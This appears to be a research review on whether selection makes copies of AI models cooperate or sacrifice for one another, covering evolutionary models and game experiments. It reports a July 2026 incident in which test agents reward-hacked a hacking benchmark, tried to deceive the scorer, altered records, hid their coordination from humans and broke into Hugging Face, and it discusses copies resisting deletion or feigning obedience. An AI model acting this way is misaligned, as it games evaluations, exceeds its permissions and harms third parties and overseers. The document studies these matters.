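Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar line in a 2026 paper on evolvable AI. According to *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), they separated "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry report that Boudry shares their worry about uncontrolled evolution but thinks they overstate how near it is. They invoke the precautionary principle, that lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. The principle supports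 acting early but doesn't settle which side is right about the timing. Rana and Singh would like regulators to assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, instead of testing only what the model can do.

Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) considers whether growing dependence could merge people and AI into one unit of selection. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. After such a merger, a copy's fate might depend more on its human partner than on its sister copies. Two copies of the accountant at rival firms would have a relatedness of 1, but selection could favour each helping its own firm against the other. This is a remote prospect because the human–AI composites would themselves have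 to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, as the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains.

### Copies that fail together

Lo and Zhao's main result concerns the risk that all copies of a model stop at once. Copies share weights and often data centres, so a flaw, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them. If people then restart only the copies that have helped them, helping works as insurance for the lineage.

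The mathematics comes from earlier work by Brennan and Lo on common risk. In their model, each type of individual inherits a probability of choosing one of two actions, and good and bad times affect everybody at once. A type's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by one growth factor per generation, so a single factor near zero can undo many large ones. The type that eventually outnumbers the rest has the highest average logarithm of its growth factor. That type may mix the two actions, even if one of them leaves more offspring on average.

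In Lo and Zhao's example, each cycle of training and deployment has a 5% chance of a shared failure. Self-serving copies spend all their earnings on further copies, while helpers give up 10% of theirs to provide a service to people. After a failure, people restart all the helpers and no other copies, and the lineage cannot restart any copies itself. The table uses numbers from one of their simulations, in which a self-serving copy leaves two copies in a normal cycle and a restarted helper leaves one. The last column follows each lineage through 19 normal cycles and one failure.

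| Share of copies that help | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, shared failure | Copies after 20 cycles, per original copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 81,000 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 99,000 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 89,000 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 71,000 |

The best share is exactly one half. If *f* is the share that helps, the part of the growth rate that depends on it is

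0.05 log *f* + 0.95 log(1 − 0.1*f*).

This is highest where 0.05/*f* = 0.095/(1 − 0.1*f*), which gives *f* = 0.5. Under the same assumptions about restarts, the best share is always the chance of failure divided by the cost of helping, up to a maximum of 1.

A self-serving copy leaves 1.90 copies on average, and a helper leaves only 1.76. If failures struck copies independently, the lineage would grow fastest with no helpers, because some self-serving copies would always survive. When a failure strikes every copy at once, only the helpers survive. Helpers leave fewer descendants on average but keep the lineage alive, which is a kind of self-sacrifice, although no copy in the model has to intend it.

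All the copies in the best lineage inherit the same disposition, which is to help half the time. An observer who saw some helping and others looking after themselves might wrongly conclude that their values had diverged.

This result assumes that copies choose separately. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao instead assume that all copies in a lineage take the same action in each cycle. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. The table applies their formulas to the same 5% chance and 10% cost. "Accuracy" is the chance that people restart a helper, and also the chance that they leave a self-serving copy switched off.

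| People's accuracy | Lineage's ability to restart itself, relative to people's | Best share of helpers if copies choose separately | If all copies act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | None | 38% | 100% |
| 80% | None | 18% | 0% |
| 100% | One fifth | 31% | 0% |

Acting alike can therefore make a lineage more or less helpful. Copies that act alike stop helping altogether once accuracy falls below about 88%, while copies that choose separately still help a little until it falls to about 74%. Real copies are probably between these two extremes. About 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Lo and Zhao cite.

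The weakest assumption, at least for present models, is that people restart copies one by one according to their conduct. If a data centre fails, the operator will normally start fresh copies from the weights, and those copies have no past conduct to judge. People can choose which model to restore, but that choice rewards the whole lineage and removes the reason for a mixture within it. Copies with long memories of their own would fit the assumption better.

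Lo and Zhao also include payment for useful work, which is closer to ordinary business. Selection favours helping every time if the reward multiplied by 2a − 1 is at least as large as the yield a copy gives up by helping, where a is the accuracy with which people direct the reward. The factor 2a − 1 plays the role of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. At 90% accuracy, a copy that gives up 10% of its yield to help needs a reward of at least 12.5%. This is another case of Boudry and Friederich's domestication, because customers pay for the behaviour they want.

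Selection in the model is also slow. In three examples where people first enforce helping and then stop, a population typically takes 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its best share. With cycles of three months to a year, that is at least 150 years. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of the chance of a shared failure, and they call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. When they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, selection produced enough helping to sustain the human population in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal yield raised this to 36.4%. They warn against reading either figure as a probability. The model describes how often copies behave in a certain way, not what they want, so it cannot show whether they would share a goal.

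### Where willingness would matter

The emulation argument depends on some copies refusing deletion and costing their lineage money by doing so. An operator can end a current model's session whether or not the copy would agree, so every lineage gets the gains that Shulman expected from fresh restarts and from discarding thousands of failed experiments. If willing and unwilling copies are equally easy to delete, selection does not favour willingness.

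Models also do not earn wages that a more productive lineage could use to outbid the others for computers. The income from a model belongs to its developer, who might spend it on more copies or on training a replacement. The income from a successful lineage could therefore fund the model that replaces it, and the lineage would then die out unless we count the replacement as its descendant. Developers also set budgets, and sacrifice does not spread under a fixed budget.

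B and C inherited human self-concern, but models need not. A chess program has a goal in a limited sense, as Boudry and Friederich observe, but no conception of itself that could make it fear being switched off. A model trained on human writing might pick up something like that fear or only imitate it. Without the fear, copies could accept deletion from the start, so their acceptance would not be evidence that selection had worked on them.

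A copy's willingness to be deleted starts to matter when the copy can resist, for instance because it controls accounts, can start other programs or can move its weights elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays $10 a day to run each copy and another $1 to guard against resistance. A model whose copies reliably accept deletion saves the firm $1 a day per copy, so it may win customers. But this would again select for obedience, not for sacrifice among copies. The firm might also end up with copies that only look obedient, as Lo and Zhao's penalty example suggests.

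Shulman's original argument applies much more fully to AI lineages outside human control. These lineages would have to find their own computers and compete for them, with no human breeder selecting among them. Their copies could resist deletion, so a lineage whose copies readily accepted it would have an advantage. The conditions the argument needs are therefore close to those that Boudry and Friederich consider most dangerous.

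### Fine-tuning and lasting memory

A copy without memory is reset after every job, which is stricter than Shulman's evening resets. Fine-tuning removes part of that protection because it changes the weights, which every later copy of that version inherits. If a company trains the accountant on records that reward closing cases quickly, all her copies may care less about getting the cases right. The company has then created a new lineage, whose copies may disagree with the old ones about what the work is for.

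Lasting memory could change each copy separately. If ten thousand copies of the accountant each kept notes on its own client for a year, they would still have the same weights, but their notes would differ on what they had promised and whom they trusted. One might come to treat its client's survival as its purpose. Another might write down that it should not let anyone erase its notes, and reread that instruction each day. Deleting a copy's notes would undo these changes, but the copy would also lose what it had learnt about its client.

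The change could spread if copies shared their notes. One misleading entry in a shared store might reach all ten thousand copies in a day, much as cheating nuclei spread between fused fungal colonies. If the developer then trained the next model on the copies' work, the change could move from the notes into the weights, and wiping every memory would no longer remove it.

Hendrycks imagines AIs that, once released, change thousands of times an hour, with the least constrained drifting furthest from their makers' intentions. He presents this as speculation and does not measure how fast goals change. The speed matters because copies that diverged within days would lose their relatedness for the trait before selection between lineages had much time to act, while copies that diverged over years would give a developer many chances to reset them.

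## Have copies of present AI models acted as one agent?

Copies of a model could act as one agent even if no market had selected them for it, because training might already have made them cooperative. The best evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to leave messages for one another, and several hundred of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent, in this sense, is a copy of a model that works on a task in many steps, using a computer, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

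Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how these agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to a record of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

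### What the agents had in common

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but one agent found that it could leave messages where others would see them. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

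Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to deceive it. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents joined, most of them hoping to learn there how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer never read the transcripts, and the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

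These agents were in an easier position than B and C, who both needed the same computer. The investigators reported nothing to suggest that one agent's success lowered another's score, and a way of deceiving the scorer would have helped them all. An agent that shared a discovery gave up little except time. Most of the messages are therefore weak evidence about sacrifice, as is the behaviour of the robots that had only large tokens to push.

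### Agents that put their own task at risk

Some of the cooperation put an agent's own result at risk. Wijk and colleagues use the term "self-risking experiments" for tests that might make an agent fail its own task but would inform the others. The scorer, for example, ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could observe it running. One agent proposed leaving behind something that would report to the message board while the scorer ran. A fault in it could spoil the agent's own result, and the agent would never see the report.

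Other agents tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to find out whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If the system did not replace it, the agent would almost certainly fail. One message told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

An agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work. It assigned some agents as recruiters, who urged agents with little budget left to run the experiments. Many of the agents they approached had already seen an improperly obtained answer and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. The recruiters argued that such agents had no score to lose, while the information could save hundreds of others.

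| The agent's position | What it did |
|---|---|
| Little budget left; others urged it to try something that might crash its run for good | Agreed, announced the test and never posted again |
| Large budget left, but believed itself disqualified | Hesitated, then agreed |
| Had promised an experiment, and believed itself disqualified | Tried to delay by two hours, then apparently gave in to pressure |
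| Had proposed the reports on the scorer, and thought its own answer was probably right | Removed its own device minutes before submitting |

The agent in the last row had thought of the method and encouraged others to use it, but withdrew when it had something to lose. It estimated that its experiment carried a risk of perhaps more than 20% and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. The agent with the large budget reached the opposite decision by similar reasoning, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

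In Hamilton's rule, the cost *c* was close to zero for most of these volunteers, as it was for a spur due to end at six o'clock. An agent that cared mainly about its own score could have accepted the recruiters' argument if it cared even slightly about the others. The experiments are good evidence that the agents gave some weight to one another's success, but much weaker evidence that they would have given up a promising task. They also risked only a score and the rest of a run that would soon end anyway, because the model's weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

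The experiments ended some runs early. In one episode, seven agents stopped within five minutes while several were testing a way to alter their own records, and another agent warned the rest not to repeat the test. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stoppages. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the tests had caused these stoppages.

### Why they helped

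Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the break-in during the hour with the most recruits, and label the reasons the agents had written down. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its own task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
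| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting its target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected something that might help with their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. But elsewhere in the transcripts, agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and wrote that they did so to help their "peers" or the "collective". Explicit exchanges of favours were rare. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, which they defined as an agent steering others towards its own task while leaving the common work to them.

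Training may explain some of this. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work directly or indirectly from the main coordinator. The volunteer that tried to delay its experiment had earlier reasoned that it should obey the collective. An agent trained to carry out requests might behave just like one that cared about its peers, until somebody it trusted more asked it to act against them.

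### Duplicates and strangers

The agents used "exact duplicate" to mean another agent with the same task, not another copy of the same model. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams. Ten hours after the first message, a newcomer with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget, contacted that agent. The older agent handed over its notes so that the newcomer could continue the research, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. This resembles an old copy stepping aside for a fresh one, but the notes were also most useful to an agent working on the same problem. The largest projects brought together agents with different tasks.

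The agents also cooperated with copies of a different model. About 95% of those in the break-in were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Sol agents accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (10%) from agents that had used the board. They may therefore have been less willing to join the break-in, but the figures are approximate, and the two models' agents may have had different budgets or starting times. The two models probably shared much of their training, so even agents of different models were probably similar.

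Sharing a model helped the agents communicate. They often understood messages that were almost unintelligible without context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that similar models working on similar tasks may share enough unstated context to understand each other. The similarity also led to duplicated work. Two agents separately came up with a personal mailbox within about five hours of each other, and the coordinator complained of too many duplicate efforts.

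The agents had rules for managing shared equipment that let them claim ownership, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave others only about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off, and considered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Several agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same author. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. This supports part of Hanson's reply to Shulman, since even copies that mostly wanted the same thing thought identification and property rules were worth the effort. It also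 partly supports Shulman, because the agents had organised hundreds of participants for several days before they adopted signatures.

### How unified was the group?

At its height, the group nearly met the definition of a unified agent. Once the break-in gathered pace, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board quickly joined it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. The agents argued mostly about who should do what and when, and seldom about the aim.

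However, if OpenAI started 20,000 agents, those on the board made up only 6% of them. They were the ones that had looked for another way to pass, usually because their task was impossible, and had then found the messages. We can't infer from their behaviour that the others would have joined, or that the board's users would have cooperated if one agent's success had meant that another lost its place.

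Another weakness is that the analysis relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because the transcripts often ran to millions of words and were too long for Wijk and colleagues to read. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that it might exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the agents' motives. When the researchers drew 100 messages at random, they traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them.

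The incident also provides no evidence of selection between lineages. OpenAI decided how many agents to start, and an agent that passed its task did not get more copies. The agents passed on notes and habits through the board, and a later group that found the board adopted the signing scheme, but none of this changed the model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it, so if anything, the copies' success at acting together led to their lineage's removal.

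### Playing against oneself

Experiments can separate the effect of meeting a copy from the effect of having an impossible task. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 and was shared equally. With two players, each point given lowered the giver's total by 0.2 and raised the other player's by 0.8. If both gave everything, each ended the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if both gave nothing.

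In the first two studies, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. They also instructed some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own points. The second study repeated the first with reworded instructions, without reminding the models each round who their partner was, and without asking for their reasoning. The table gives the average change in points contributed per round when a model was told it was playing against itself.

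| Model | Both told to favour collective welfare: first study | Second study | Both told to maximise their own points: first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The first study suggests that selfish models trust their copies, and that public-spirited ones are oddly suspicious of them. Neither effect held up well after the changes. The increase among selfish models almost disappeared for GPT-4o, shrank for Claude Sonnet 4, and reversed for the other two. Long and Teplica emphasise that differences remained, especially in the first round, but an effect that depends this much on wording is poor evidence that models have a settled attitude to their copies. Because the researchers changed three things at once, we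 can't tell which one mattered. The repeated reminders may have made the models suspicious, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them in what reads like exasperation.

In the third study, four real copies of one model played together with the same instructions. When they knew they were playing against themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 copies that put collective welfare first contributed up to about 2.5 points more, and selfish Qwen3 copies increased their contributions by a similar amount. Selfish Llama 4 copies gave less and stopped contributing earlier, and GPT-4o showed no reliable difference. Seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, but they differed in direction.

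Games that test a model's loyalty to its copies need a comparison with strangers, because the model may be generous to anybody, which could be mistaken for loyalty. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time in a one-round public goods game for four players when it answered immediately. Having it reflect on its first decision reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

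### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with a score from 0 to 100% for how similar the other player was. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. With one, six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by a score of 60 to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. When the researchers named the test that supposedly produced the score, Haiku's cooperation rose with the score, as it had for the six models.

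To explain the pattern, Kundu and colleagues propose that a player considering a switch in strategy expects a similar partner to switch too, with probability *b*. For two players, this amounts to the rule that *homo moralis* follows, with the similarity score in place of the index of assortativity. Suppose that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defector gets 3. A defector who considers cooperating expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 if *b* is above one half. Cooperation is then also stable, because a cooperator who switched to defection would expect 3 − 2*b*, which is less than 2.

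The models that cooperated seem to have done so largely for selfish reasons. The researchers used another AI model to classify the written reasoning, and it found concern for the player's own payoff in every setting but hardly any for the players' total. At high scores, up to 96% of the reasoning included the thought that a similar partner would make the same choice. Long and Teplica note that written reasoning is an imperfect guide, but if it is accurate here, these models cooperated for the same reason as the selfish copy that agrees to a draw and backs out after losing it.

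The same theory also explains why cooperation gets harder in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that at a stable outcome, a player's payoff can fall short of the best common strategy by no more than

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)),

where *R* is the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs and *n* is the number of players. With a similarity of 0.9, the limit is 10% of *R* for two players and 27% for four, and for a hundred players it is almost the whole of *R*. Exact copies, with *b* equal to 1, lose nothing at any size. This is only a worst case, and many games do better, but the models did cooperate much less when there were more than two players.

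By their definition, exact copies must have the same underlying model, instructions and supporting software. The agents on OpenAI's message board had different tasks and histories, so they would not count as exact copies.

Most models were also easy to persuade that they were alike. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the supposed similarity came from comparing random dice rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma usually recognised the dice as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the similarity score reached 100%. On a difficult exam, the models often gave different answers, and they defected almost every time when the score was based on how often they agreed. When they judged the similarity themselves by reading one another's answers and explanations, they rated it high and cooperated more than half the time.

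This makes cooperation between copies vulnerable to outsiders, because a rival could collect the benefits by falsely claiming to be a copy, or merely by explaining itself in a familiar way. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), which found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason the same way, not on whether the partner was the same model. Copies that had begun to reason differently after the fork might therefore stop cooperating even though each knew the other had the same weights.

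### Simulated populations

None of these games lets successful players multiply, but other researchers simulate populations in which they do. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose agents played a game in which one could give something up to benefit another. After each generation, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. It did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5.

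The three results differ even though the rules were the same, so the outcome depended heavily on the model. Selection also may not have caused the changes. A model asked to write a new strategy might drift towards generous or mean ones regardless of which agents had survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition, with copying and change but no selection. It also doesn't tell its agents the rules of the market, so they cannot plan around them.

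In these populations, agents inherit instructions or advice while the weights stay the same. Selection therefore acts on the notes that copies pass on, and it could favour notes that encourage generosity without making any model more devoted to its copies.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes nearer to competition between models. It simulates users who each choose a model and a general attitude for their agent. Users tend to imitate a randomly chosen user if that user's agent earned more. The agents play in groups of 4 or 64 for up to 2,000 generations. One model can therefore become more common as another becomes rarer, but the users decide what spreads, like the breeders Boudry and Friederich describe. The groups are also random, so copies don't get the advantage that kin selection gives to relatives who stay together.

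Other simulations are weaker evidence about copies' own motives, because the designers supply the motives or leave no room for sacrifice. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) follows lineages of agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, but assigns each agent a moral type in its instructions. One type is told to care only about surviving and having as many children as possible, and not to help those children. If its descendants thrived, this would show that the strategy succeeds in that world, but not that a model would come to adopt it.

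In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had more than 200 agents decide where to live in a simulated city, where the best choice for one agent could conflict with the best choice for everyone. They argue that choosing a model for such a simulation also means choosing how egoistic or altruistic its agents will be.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents with plenty of food reproduced without being told to, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps with very few deaths. The experimenters switched off sharing and attacking for this test, so parents could not give up anything for their copies.
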